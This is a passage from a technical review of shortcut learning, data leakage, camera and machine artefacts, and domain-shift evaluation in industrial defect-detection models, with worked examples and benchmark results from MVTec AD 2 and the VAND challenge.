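The method needs more evidence than this. A score that starts at 100% cannot rise, and it may stay there because the objects are easy to tell apart. The face dataset has 165 images, 15% of them used for testing, so a rise of 10 points amounts to two or three images. Erukude and colleagues warn that finding no signal does not prove that a dataset is unbiased. A follow-up, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), adds scrambling to the transforms.

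### The same part in training and test

A background-only classifier can also score well by recognising individual parts. Suppose a team takes ten pictures of each part and sets aside 20% of all the pictures at random for testing. The chance that none of the other nine pictures of a test part is in the training set is 0.2⁹, less than one in a million. The classifier can then use a speck of dust on the tray to recognise the part and assign the label it learned in training. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all pictures of a part in the same set. An auditor can run the test with both kinds of split to tell whether a cue is specific to individual parts or shared by the whole class.

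Such leakage raises the score of an ordinary inspection model in the same way. *VISION Datasets* (2023), which brings together industrial inspection datasets from many contributors, could not rule out leakage in the original splits. It removed files with identical contents and trained a network to measure how similar two defects look. It then used the most similar pair of defects across any two images to decide whether those images belonged together.

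Other inspection teams avoided the problem by keeping images from the same source together. *Obstruction level detection of sewer videos using convolutional neural networks* (2020) divided 592 videos into training and validation sets before extracting frames, because frames from the same video are not independent. Jia and colleagues grouped wafers by manufacturing lot, since neighbouring wafers in a lot tend to share defect patterns.

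Grouping fails when the group labels are wrong. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, built a benchmark of 56,972 items from drone photographs of power lines. They grouped the items by an identifier taken from the file names, and their software checked that no group appeared in both the training and test sets. It also compared perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking images. A later audit found that 97.7% of the defect-detection test items and 99.6% of the defect-classification test items came from photographs that also supplied training items. Comparing hashes could not reveal this overlap because crops from different parts of one photograph do not look alike.

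Hashes can also wrongly flag many images as duplicates. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-scan collections, found that a common hash at a common setting flagged 93% of the test images in a control set of chest X-rays. Standardised scans of the same anatomy in the same pose look so similar that their hashes match. The audit switched to the correlation between pixel values, which flagged 460 test images in one brain-scan collection at a threshold of 0.98 and 432 at 0.995. The paper takes that stability as a sign of true duplicates. Photographs of identical bottles in identical positions would probably cause the same problem for hashes as the X-rays did.

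How much does leakage inflate a score? The answers vary widely:

- Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, audited nine public collections of discarded electronics, which serve to recognise hardware, not defects. Of 87,830 images, 42% were copies of others in the same collection. For their own dataset, they calculated that a random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training. They then deliberately put back the near-duplicates of 37% of their test images. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when people had labelled the test images, but by 3.0 points when a model had. A network that memorises a duplicate repeats its label, including the model's mistakes.
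- *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) compared 17 methods. Their mean balanced accuracy was 81.5% when nuts from the same acquisition could fall on both sides of the split, and 82.8% when they could not. Grouping did not lower the score at all. One possible reason is that a single acquisition contained both sound and damaged nuts, in which case recognising it would not help.
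- Zhang and colleagues discovered that in two of their comparisons they had reused networks that had already seen about 70% of the test items. The apparent lead of a vision-language model over ResNet-50 disappeared after they retrained both.

The power-line study also shows how easy it is to misread such a comparison. ResNet-50 had an average recall of 94.6% across six classes when all the transmission towers in the test set also appeared in training, and 68.5% on nine towers that did not. More than half of that drop came from one rare class, where recall fell from 83% to zero. On a new split with 14 unseen towers, recall averaged 95.1% over three training runs.

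Test images can also be duplicated in the data used to pre-train an encoder. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) cites checks by the makers of large models, who found that from less than 1% to 21.5% of the images in common test sets overlapped with their training data. A grouped split of a factory's own images does not prevent this leakage, though private production images are unlikely to be in a public training set.

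### Physical sources of a camera signature

A blank corner can identify a camera because no sensor records a uniform surface uniformly. A simple model of what one pixel records is

value = (1 + *k*) × *x* + *d* + *n*,

where *x* is the light that reaches the pixel. The gain error *k* is the sensor's fixed pattern, described earlier. The dark signal *d* comes from electrons that heat releases in the sensor, so it grows with temperature and exposure time. The last term, *n*, is random noise, which changes with every picture.

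In an example with invented numbers, a patch of 400 pixels is enough to tell two sensors apart. Let *x* be 100 grey levels, and let the gain errors have a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 0.5 grey levels, and the random noise a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. The pattern is too weak to see in a single pixel. For a patch from a fixed place on the sensor, we subtract the patch's average, multiply each pixel by one sensor's known pattern at that place and add up the results. The sum averages 400 × 0.5² = 100 if the patch came from that sensor and zero if it came from another. Random noise contributes a standard deviation of √400 × 0.5 × 2 = 20 in both cases, so the two averages are five standard deviations apart.

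A classifier would have to learn the pattern from examples, and shrinking or compressing the image weakens it. The dark signal also varies with temperature, so a single camera can leave different traces on a cold morning and a warm afternoon.

Lenses leave coarser traces, which a network can detect more easily. A lens magnifies blue and red light by slightly different amounts, so edges have coloured fringes that widen away from the centre of the picture. Radial distortion also increases away from the centre, and most lenses darken the corners. An auditor who cuts patches from the corners therefore samples the area where these traces are strongest.

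### Reading the processing from an encoder

A camera's traces matter to an inspection model only if they survive into the numbers that the model works with. Ramos and colleagues, who found such traces, worked with 47 encoders from three families, which differ in how they learned:

- Supervised encoders learned to name the object in each picture.
- Self-supervised encoders learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture.
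- Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions.

For each kind of processing, the researchers gave every training picture a random setting, which broke any link between a picture's content and its processing. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier then recovered the setting from the encoder's output.

| Processing | Settings | Chance | Best encoders |
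|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Three quality levels, each with full or reduced colour detail | 17% | Above 80% |
| Sharpening | None and two strengths | 33% | Above 80% |
| Resizing | Original, half and double size | 33% | Above 80% |
| Interpolation | Four rules for calculating new pixels | 25% | Well above chance, but the hardest to recover |

Most people would not notice the compression at any of the three JPEG quality levels, 75, 85 and 95. A vision-language encoder built on the ConvNeXt network did best on every kind of processing.

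The researchers could not assign cameras at random, so they collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings. Content and camera are linked in these photographs. For example, people who photograph birds tend to own long lenses, so a classifier could infer the focal length from the bird. The researchers kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split and blanked out the central 95% of every image, leaving a thin frame round the edge. With this much hidden, the encoders could no longer recognise objects.

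Random guessing among nine camera manufacturers is right 11% of the time. Using only the thin frame left visible by the mask, the classifier exceeded 20% accuracy with every vision-language encoder and 30% with some. With some supervised encoders it fell short of 20%, and with self-supervised encoders it never exceeded 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which confirms that the image content had helped identify the camera.

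These scores are modest compared with those for processing. They also measure only how well camera makes and models can be identified, so they do not show whether an encoder's output would distinguish two identical cameras on neighbouring production lines.

### When processing agrees or conflicts with the label

Ramos and colleagues next tested whether the traces affect recognition. They classified each test picture by the labels of the training pictures closest to it in the encoder's output, and varied which training pictures had the same processing as the test picture.

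Suppose, for example, that the distance between two pictures is the sum of their difference in content and their difference in processing. The nearest training picture of the right class is 4 units away in content, the nearest of a wrong class is 6 units away, and a mismatch in processing adds 3.

| Training pictures processed like the test picture | Distance to right class | Distance to wrong class | Verdict |
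|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 6 | Right |
| None | 7 | 9 | Right |
| Only the right class | 4 | 9 | Right, by a wider margin |
| Only the wrong classes | 7 | 6 | Wrong |

Accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline when all the training pictures were processed differently from the test picture, or when the researchers assigned the processing settings at random. When processing was correlated with the class, it had a large effect on some encoders, raising accuracy where it agreed with the label and lowering it where it conflicted. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and interpolation had almost none.

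A common robustness test, which recompresses all the test images and checks whether accuracy holds up, covers only the second row of the table. The last row is the dangerous case, in which a factory stores images of good parts compressed and images of defective parts uncompressed, then has to judge a defective part from a compressed image. An anomaly detector can fail even in the second row, because it compares a distance with a fixed threshold and a mismatch raises or lowers that distance, as the change of resizing method did.

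For the test of matching phone and digital-camera photographs, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both types of camera, keeping the same angle, with the flash off and the other settings on automatic. The type of camera used for the other pictures in the collection affected every encoder, though not equally. Because each pair shows the same subject, differences in what people photograph with each type of camera can't explain the result.

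### Which encoders are most affected

Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, mainly those built on ConvNeXt. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected. In the Flickr collection, 70% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's output were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The share was 53% for one supervised encoder and 54% for the self-supervised DINOv2.

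Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to augmentation, the random changes that engineers make to training pictures. Self-supervised training typically shifts or removes a picture's colours, or blurs it, and trains the network to give the same output anyway. The network learns to ignore much of what a camera or a compression program alters. Vision-language training usually doesn't change the pictures this strongly.

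They tested this explanation by training a vision-language encoder with and without colour shifts, greyscale conversion and blurring. With these augmentations, a linear classifier was much less accurate at identifying how an image had been processed, and processing affected recognition much less. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, is an exception because it retains less information about JPEG compression even though its makers did not use heavy augmentation. The cause is only partly known.

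Self-supervised encoders are not necessarily the best choice for inspection, because an encoder that has learned to ignore shifts in colour and sharpness may also be less sensitive to discoloured plastic or a worn, slightly blurred print. The audit tested the encoders only on recognising everyday subjects, so a team would have to check how well they detect its own defects.

### From a readable artefact to a shortcut

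All these audits show that a classifier can detect an artefact in the images, and the background-only tests also show that the artefact predicts the label. Neither result shows that a particular inspection model uses it. In PlantVillage, for example, eight background pixels are enough to predict the class 49% of the time, yet accuracy dropped by less than 1 point when researchers trained a network on leaves without backgrounds. A network could therefore do almost as well without the background, but it is still unknown whether the one trained on full images had relied on it.

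A high audit score is a much stronger reason for concern than one just above chance, as the linear case from the theory section illustrates. There the artefact alone was right 97.7% of the time, and the best rule gave it four times the weight of the defect feature. If an audit had found that the artefact alone was right only 60% of the time, its noise would have had a standard deviation of about 3.95 instead of 0.5, and the best rule would have given it a weight of 1/3.95² = 0.064, compared with 1 for the defect. Deep networks can rely on an easily available artefact more than this rule would, so a low score does not guarantee that a network ignores the artefact.

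*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) proposes a more direct test of the model. The test evaluates a classifier on the original pictures, on the leaf alone and on the background alone, and expresses the classifier's dependence on the background as a single coefficient. But the cut-out pictures don't look like ordinary training data, so the test has the same weakness as masks.

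An audit can also find nothing when the dataset does contain a shortcut. A random forest trained on eight pixels would miss a faint sensor pattern that a large network might learn. An audit that removes the object from the image also removes every artefact on it, so it would have missed the letters on the back of the castings, which identified the mould.

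## Tests on machines, microscopes and sites left out of training

An audit can show that a camera or site leaves detectable traces in the images, but not how much those traces will hurt a model's performance on another machine. To measure that, an engineer trains the model without images from one machine and then tests it on images from that machine.

### Leaving one machine out

Suppose a company has images from four inspection stations, A to D. An engineer trains a model on A, B and C, tests it on D, and repeats this with each of the other stations left out. The engineer then trains and tests another model on a random split, in which every station contributes images to both the training and test sets. If the random split gives 95% and the left-out stations average 80%, the 95% is a poor forecast of how a model will perform at a fifth station.

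The engineer must choose the threshold, the length of training and every other setting using only images from the training stations. If the engineer picks the threshold that works best on station D, D no longer represents new equipment.

Even then, the 15-point difference can be misleading, because leaving out D removes about a quarter of the training images and D may handle harder parts. A stricter comparison is to reserve half of D's parts for testing and train two models on equal numbers of images. One model is trained only on images from A, B and C, and the other also on some images of D's remaining parts. Both are tested on the same images, so the difference between their scores comes from whether they were trained on D.

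### Why machines count for more than images

*Machine Learning Modeling for Real-Time Melt Pool Monitoring* (2026) reports a classifier for images of the melt pool, the small pool of molten metal under a 3D printer's laser. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.945 on test images. All 1,200 images in the dataset came from one session on one machine, and the paper advises caution about other printers and imaging conditions. More images from that session would make the F1 estimate more precise, but would not reduce the uncertainty about the classifier's score on another printer.

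A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be a model's average accuracy across machines, and let τ be the standard deviation of its true accuracy from one machine to another. With *n* independent test images from each of *M* machines, the standard error of the measured average is

√[(τ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *M*].

More images per machine shrink only the second term. If *p* is 85% and τ is 10 percentage points, the results are:

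| Machines | Images per machine | Total images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 2.6 |

Taking ten times as many images from the same four machines does not visibly reduce the error, whereas spreading the original 4,000 images over 16 machines halves it. The formula also slightly underestimates the error in a leave-one-out test, because the models share most of their training images and so their scores are not fully independent.

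A factory may care less about a model's average performance than about whether it will work on the next machine. Passing on all five tested machines is weak evidence of that, because a model that fails on 45% of machines would still pass on five random ones about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with similar confidence, the model would have to pass on 29 machines in a row. These figures assume that the tested machines are a random sample of those the model will serve, which is doubtful if a company bought all the tested machines together from one supplier.

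Results can vary a great deal when a test covers only a few groups. In the power-line benchmark described earlier, average recall differed by almost 27 points between two sets of unseen towers.

### Three explanations of a drop

A model can do worse on a left-out machine for at least three reasons:

- **It read the machine's identity.** In training, station A produced mostly defective parts, so the model learned to flag whatever looks like station A.
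- **The new machine looks unfamiliar.** The model judges the defect, but its rule does not work at the new machine's brightness, scale or noise level.
- **The new images do not show the defect.** The camera is too coarse, say, or the angle hides the crack.

A model that reads the machine's identity makes a recognisable pattern of errors. Suppose the model uses the defect feature from the linear case, *x*₁ = *y* + noise with standard deviation 1, and can perfectly tell apart two stations, A and B. In training, 80% of the parts from A are defective and 20% of those from B. The best rule adds the logarithm of the station's odds of a defect to the evidence from the part, 2*x*₁. This logarithm is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. The rule therefore flags a part from A when *x*₁ is above −0.69, but a part from B only when *x*₁ is above 0.69.

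| | Station ignored | Station used: A | Station used: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good parts flagged | 15.9% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| Defective parts passed | 15.9% | 4.5% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy at the training defect rates | 84.1% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

Using the station raises accuracy by almost 5 points as long as the defect rates stay the same. If B's defect rate rises to 80%, accuracy there falls to 69%.

To look for this pattern, the engineer uses images held out from training to calculate each training machine's false alarm rate among good parts and miss rate among defective parts, then checks whether false alarm rates rise and miss rates fall as the machines' defect rates in training increase. Total misses are not a suitable measure, because a machine that makes more defective parts will have more of them whatever features the model uses. The check also needs more than two machines, because with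 only two, a dirty lens on one could produce the same pattern by accident.

A more decisive test is to retrain the model after rebalancing the labels so that the proportion of defective parts is the same for every machine. In the example, the station then carries no information about the label, and all four error rates return to 15.9%. If the score on left-out machines also rises, machine identity explains at least part of the drop. Discarding surplus images is safer than giving the rare ones extra weight, because the large models tested by Sagawa and colleagues still relied on the artefact after reweighting. Discarding also shrinks the training set, so a control model should be trained with the same number of images removed at random.

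Engineers can instead rebalance the test images without retraining the model. Kooi gives the extreme case of a model that can only tell two scanner manufacturers apart. It can classify the training scans perfectly, but its accuracy is 50% on a test set where half the scans of each disease come from each manufacturer's scanners.

Retraining on labelled images from the new machine tests whether those images show the defect. A high score on images of other parts taken with that machine means that they do, so the earlier drop had another cause. A low score is harder to interpret, because too few training images or unreliable labels would also lower the score. Asking an experienced inspector to judge the new images can help determine whether the defect is visible in them.

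If a model fails on a new machine only because the images look unfamiliar, it may still score defective parts higher than good ones but have its threshold in the wrong place. One melt-pool monitor, moved to a printer with a different camera and alloy, classified every image as abnormal, which amounts to 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. The area under the ROC curve would show whether a new threshold could fix the problem.

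A model trained only on images from a single machine cannot use the machine's identity as a shortcut, because that identity is the same for every label. The model might still use another shortcut, such as the time of day, if defects were more common in the afternoon. The following studies of microscopes, wafers and welds trained mostly on one source at a time, so their drops in performance need a different explanation.

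### One electron microscope, several settings

Sytwu, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2023), in *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Machine Learning Analysis*, varied one condition at a time, which factory studies rarely do. Every image came from the same camera and the same transmission electron microscope, which forms an image from electrons that pass through a thin sample. For each condition, the researchers trained five networks to mark which pixels belonged to nanoparticles, then tested them on images taken under the other conditions. They scored the networks by F1 calculated over pixels.

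| What varied | Conditions | Performance under the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Four sessions with the same nominal settings | Poor at first, much better after a correction for uneven illumination |
| Magnification | Four, including 0.02 and 0.042 nanometres per pixel | Worse, especially when the scales were far apart |
| Electron dose | 80, 423 and 884 electrons per square ångström | Worse for every network |
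| Particle diameter | 2.2, 5 and 10 nanometres | Equally good on the two larger sizes, uneven on the smallest |
| Material | Gold, silver and cadmium selenide | Mixed; networks trained on silver did well on gold |

The comparison between sessions is the most troubling for a factory, because nobody had intentionally changed anything. Sytwu and colleagues corrected for the difference by estimating the smooth pattern of illumination in each image and dividing the image by it. This required no new labels. It hardly affected scores within a session, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to apply it. The particles had evidently been visible in the uncorrected images, and the networks had failed because those images differed from their training images.

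Changing the dose, which sets how noisy an image is, biased the measurements. Networks tested at a higher dose than they had trained on marked too much of the image as particle, and those tested at a lower dose marked too little. Particle sizes measured from the output would therefore be wrong in a way that looks like a real change in the sample.

The researchers reduced this problem by adding artificial noise to high-dose training images. When the amount of noise suited the test images, the networks matched or beat networks trained on real images at that dose. When the amount was random for each training image, which is more realistic if the future dose is unknown, the networks still did well at a dose of 423 electrons but not at 80.

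Every network had difficulty with 2.2-nanometre particles, including the networks trained on them, probably because the particles are barely visible in the images. But Sytwu and colleagues also noticed that the networks seemed to mark some particles that the human labeller had missed, which would count as errors. A model's score can likewise drop on a new machine because of the labels, if the inspectors there miss more defects or apply a different standard.

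### Wafers, solar cells and welds

Large drops also occur with industrial images. Poniatowski, Gentner and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used electron-microscope images from the chipmaker Infineon. A network had to distinguish particles, such as dust on the wafer, from point defects, which are impurities in the material. The images came from three product types whose surfaces form different backgrounds: plain, horizontal lines and square shapes. The table gives the accuracy of the largest network, ResNet101.

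| Training images | Tested on plain | Tested on lines | Tested on squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.1% | 81.0% | 66.9% |
| Lines | 69.9% | 98.2% | 58.3% |
| Squares | 87.6% | 79.9% | 97.1% |
| Plain, plus 5% of lines | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.5% |
| Plain, plus 5% of squares | 94.8% | 84.1% | 87.3% |

On squares, the network trained on plain backgrounds does no better than one that always chose the most common class, which makes up about 67% of the images. Accuracy is at least 97% when the training images show the same product, so the defects are visible in all three sets. Unfamiliar backgrounds are therefore the best explanation of the drop.

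Adding 5% of the images with lines, fewer than 60, to the training data raised accuracy on lines from 81.0% to 92.8%. It also raised accuracy on squares from 66.9% to 84.5%, although the network had trained on no images with squares. The two smaller networks also improved on squares, by 6 and 17 points. Perhaps a network that trains on two backgrounds learns to rely less on the appearance of either. If so, a few images from a second machine might help on a third, but three products are too few to be confident of this. The images were also grouped by product, not by inspection tool, so the figures do not show what would happen if Infineon replaced a microscope.

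In solar-cell inspection, product and equipment often change together. Manufacturers pass a current through a cell to make it glow, and defects change the glow. *Photovoltaic Defect Image Generator with Boundary Alignment Smoothing Constraint* (2025) describes a public dataset in which images from different production lines vary in resolution, background brightness and the spacing of the cell's grid lines. Grid spacing is a feature of the product, while resolution usually depends on the camera. *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) adds that noise and defects also change between imaging devices and production batches. A single score on a production line left out of training would combine the effects of all these changes.

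Welding is a harder test because the camera records the process rather than the finished part. In *A cross-process welding penetration status prediction algorithm based on unsupervised domain adaptation*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) classified images of the molten metal by whether the weld had penetrated the joint. They had three datasets from arc welding and three from laser welding, each with 4,300 to 4,900 images. Within each process, the datasets differed in welding settings and in how the camera recorded the weld.

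A network trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same process averaged 54.8% for arc welding and 51.9% for laser welding. Both averages are close to guessing, since there were only two possible answers. The camera and the welding settings changed together, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the failure. Sharing a camera did not guarantee success. Two of the laser datasets came from the same camera, one with a filter and an extra lamp and one without. Transfer between them gave both the best result for laser welding (60.7%) and the worst (48.1%), depending on which dataset the network had trained on.

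Li and colleagues then retrained the networks on labelled images from the new dataset. Average accuracy on that dataset rose by 44 points for arc welding and 47 for laser welding, to about 99%, so the new images evidently showed whether the weld had penetrated. The 99% may be too high, because the cameras took 90 or 200 pictures a second and near-identical frames could have ended up in both the training and test sets. Retraining also lowered accuracy on the original dataset by more than 20 points. A company that adapts a shared model to a new machine should therefore test it again on the old ones.

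Their main method needs no labels from the new dataset. It trains the network so that a second network cannot identify from its features which dataset an image came from. It also adds the new images that the network classifies most confidently to the training set, using its predictions as labels, and then restarts training, each time with a larger share of the new images. Average accuracy reached 91% within each process and about 81% between arc and laser welding. These results are further evidence that the new images contained useful information but had been unfamiliar to the network.

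Without this adaptation, networks trained on arc welding and tested on laser welding, or the reverse, averaged only about 37% accuracy, and all 18 combinations of datasets scored below 50%. If the two classes were about equally common, a network that had learned nothing useful would score around 50%, so something these networks had learned must have led to wrong answers on the other process. Alternatively, they may have assigned nearly every image to the rarer class. Separate error rates for the two classes, unlike overall accuracy, would distinguish these explanations.

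### Printers with a fingerprint

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on several machines uses their identity. In 3D printing, at least, a model could do so, because the surface of a part carries traces of the printer that made it. According to Notebookcheck's *AI model achieves high accuracy in identifying source of 3D-printed parts*, University of Illinois researchers trained a network to identify a part's printer from photographs of its surface, using 9,192 parts from 21 machines and four printing processes. The University of Illinois' *3D printers leave hidden ‘fingerprints’ that reveal part origins* reports that one square millimetre of surface was enough to identify the source with 98% accuracy.

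A printer's fingerprint helps a classifier predict defects only if the printers differ in quality, which can happen even when they are nominally identical. 3D Printing Industry's *AI system learns each 3D printer's personality to cut manufacturing defects* describes a test of three nominally identical printers at the IMDEA Materials Institute in Madrid. Measurements of the printed output, including weight, showed that each machine behaved differently. If one printer in a fleet makes more rejects than the others, a defect classifier could learn the surface texture that printer leaves and gain accuracy on a random split, as in the example with stations A and B. Masking the background would not prevent this, because the fingerprint is on the part itself.

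To expose the shortcut, the engineer has to group the images by printer. Even if each part stays on one side of the split, other parts from the same printer would carry the same texture on the other side. More generally, the group should be the largest unit that will change in use. A model that will move to another factory needs a test that leaves out a whole factory, including its lamps, its staff and their habits of sorting parts.

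### Artefacts that every machine shares

Testing on a machine left out of training reveals only shortcuts that work differently on that machine. If inspectors at all four stations put a sticker on defective parts before photographing them, a model that detects stickers will do well whichever station the engineer leaves out. The same applies if every site photographs its rejects on a separate bench with a similar lamp. In both cases, the test would appear to confirm that the model works everywhere.

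Some shared cues come from the product. *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* notes that manufacturing images often show nearly identical parts with defects of the same type or in the same place, which encourages shortcuts. If one tool design chips the same corner of a part on every machine, a model could learn to flag any change at that corner, including harmless reflections, and ignore the rest of the part. It would pass every leave-one-machine-out test but miss a chip on another edge.

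When the score drops, the engineer has to find out which difference between machines caused it. Kooi describes how a team investigated this for a model that detects lung nodules. The model scored between 0.6 and 0.9 on scanners from four manufacturers, but its scores varied just as much with nodule size, so either could have explained the differences. The team then measured the sharpness of each image, which depends partly on the manufacturer's software, and found that the model was not robust to changes in sharpness. They added blurred and sharpened images to the training data, and performance improved.

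An inspection team can do the same with brightness, noise or scale if it has enough images at each level from more than one machine. Otherwise it has to vary the suspected cause directly, for instance by changing only the lamp on one station or photographing the same parts on each machine.

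## Benchmarks with changed lighting and reports from production lines

Photographing the same parts under different lighting is the most direct way to test how a lighting change affects a model. Most inspection benchmarks contain no such image pairs because their makers kept the lighting nearly constant. A few newer benchmarks include them, and companies have begun to release images from their own production lines.

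### Why scores on older benchmarks are too high

INP-Former is an anomaly detector that summarises the normal patterns in an image and tries to rebuild the image's features from that summary. It treats whatever it rebuilds badly as a defect. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) measured an area under the ROC curve of 99.67% on MVTec AD and 63.39% on its successor, MVTec AD 2 (guessing gives 50%). They retrained the detector for each dataset, but some of the MVTec AD 2 test images have lighting that is absent from the training images. The gap therefore reflects both harder products and changed lighting.

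Krassnig and Gruber (2025) argue in *ISP-AD* that most public datasets show products under near-ideal imaging conditions, so researchers overestimate how well detectors would work in a factory. If no image contains a stray shadow, a detector can treat every dark patch as a stain without lowering its score.

Plain backgrounds also help detectors score higher. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD that replaces the original backgrounds with random textures but keeps the same defects and the same training and test split. Popular detectors scored 1.7 to 16 percentage points lower on this version than on the original, and their ranking sometimes changed.

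Some testing habits raise the scores further. Baitieva and colleagues, at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, criticise the practice of stopping training wherever the score on the test images is best. In their own experiment on images from a production line, a detector called SimpleNet scored 68.4% after a fixed 160 rounds of training, but 82.5% when they used a separate validation set to choose when to stop, which was after about 12 rounds.

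They also object to cropping images to the centre, which removes false alarms near the edge but would also hide real defects there. INP-Former's standard settings for MVTec AD shrink each image to 448 by 448 pixels and keep only the central 392 by 392, which discards 23% of the image. Liang and Osorio Rivera used whole images for MVTec AD 2, where some defects lie at the edge.

### MVTec AD 2: the same scenes in different light

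*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products, including cans, vials, fabric and rice. Some products are transparent or lie in overlapping heaps, and some defects are extremely small. According to *SuperAD* (2025), each product appears in at least four lighting conditions: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources.

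All the training images have regular light. MVTec, the software company behind the dataset, provides two test sets of the same scenes, one in regular light and one in varied light, and keeps the correct answers secret. Because the parts and defects are the same, a difference in score can be attributed to the light. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Benchmarks to Reality* that the lighting in the varied set is drawn at random from the product's four to six conditions. These include regular light, so roughly a fifth of the "varied" images have the same light as the training images, and the measured drop somewhat understates the effect of new light.

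The main score is F1 calculated over pixels, which requires the detector's designer to fix a threshold. It pools the pixels of all test images of a product, so large defects affect it most. Suppose one defect covers 9,100 pixels and nine others cover 100 each. A detector that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other nine has a precision of 100%, a recall of 91% and an F1 of 0.95.

A second measure, AU-PRO (area under the per-region overlap curve), gives every defect equal weight and needs no fixed threshold. As the threshold falls, the detector marks more of each defect but also more good pixels. AU-PRO is the average share of each defect that the detector marks, taken over all thresholds that keep the share of good pixels wrongly marked within a set limit. Raising that limit from 5% to 30% increased the score for the same INP-Former outputs from 26.67% to 54.86%.

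### The VAND challenge in 2025 and 2026

VAND (Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection) is a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR. For its 2024 challenge, the organisers artificially altered MVTec AD images. In 2025 they switched to MVTec AD 2, which has real lighting changes. Teams could submit results twice a week, which limited how far they could tune a detector to the hidden test sets. The table gives pixel-level F1, averaged over the eight products.

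| Detector | Regular light | Mixed light | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, baseline at launch | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Reverse distillation, baseline at launch | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8% |
| MSFlow, baseline at launch | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| RoBiS, runner-up in 2025 | 51.0 | 46.5 | 9% |
| ISVL, winner in 2025 | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| SuperADD, entry in 2026 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 5% |

Of the seven baseline detectors, MSFlow ranked first in regular light but fourth in mixed light. A factory that chose it for its results in regular light would have passed over three detectors that did better in mixed light. PatchCore's small relative drop does not show robustness, because its score was already very low in regular light.

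The 2025 teams did much better by using larger images, stronger encoders and training images with artificially varied lighting. They could use a different design for each product. VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026) kept MVTec AD 2 for its industrial track but required one design with the same settings for all eight products.

The best published scores appear to be those in *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), which was written before the official ranking. Its detector works like PatchCore but uses a newer encoder, DINOv3, and examines each image in overlapping tiles. To imitate changes in exposure, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of the training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. They set the threshold using only defect-free images.

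SuperADD beat the 2025 winner by 3.6 points in regular light and 2.9 in mixed light. Its score fell by a slightly larger percentage than the winner's from regular to mixed light, so the progress came from better defect detection in general rather than a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar light.

The average also hides large differences between products. Almost four-fifths of SuperADD's total drop came from two of them:

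| Product | Regular light | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Wall plugs | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Fabric | 88.5 | 86.1 |
| Walnuts | 70.9 | 68.8 |
| Vial | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Sheet metal | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Rice | 73.8 | 74.3 |

The change in lighting hardly affected the results for six products. The detector was already weak on cans, whose reflective metal makes them sensitive to lighting, and it found practically nothing on them after the change. The average of 54.4 is therefore a poor guide to performance on cans.

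Settings tuned on an older benchmark can make a detector more sensitive to changes in lighting. INP-Former summarises each image as one or more patterns called prototypes. Its designers chose six, which scored 99.67% on MVTec AD, compared with 98.37% for one. Liang and Osorio Rivera submitted both versions to the MVTec AD 2 server. Between regular and mixed light, AU-PRO fell from 34.5% to 28.5% with six prototypes and from 37.1% to 34.0% with one. The six-prototype version lost almost twice as much, though they trained each version only once.

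### What a drop under new light can show

The detectors were trained only on good items in regular light, so a learned link between lighting and defects cannot explain any of these drops. The scoring rules treat the new light as abnormal, just as they did the change of resizing method.

Part of a drop may also come from mixing lighting conditions in one test set. Suppose a good part scores 10 and a defective one 14 in regular light, and they score 15 and 19 under a brighter lamp. The detector separates them perfectly in either light. In a pooled test, however, the defective part in regular light scores below the good part under the brighter lamp. One of the four pairings of a defective part with a good one is then in the wrong order, and the area under the ROC curve falls from 100% to 75%. A separate threshold for each lighting condition would classify all four images correctly.

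AU-PRO has the same weakness when it pools images from several lamps. *SuperAD* reports that MSFlow's AU-PRO fell by 51.1% in mixed light, so one badly chosen threshold does not fully explain its fall in F1. MSFlow may still have been able to find the defects under each lamp separately. MVTec's public test images cover every lighting condition and come with outlined defects, so researchers can check this.

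Roming and colleagues describe the defects in the public images of cans as barely visible to the human eye. A badly placed lamp could hide such defects completely, and then no change to the detector would help.

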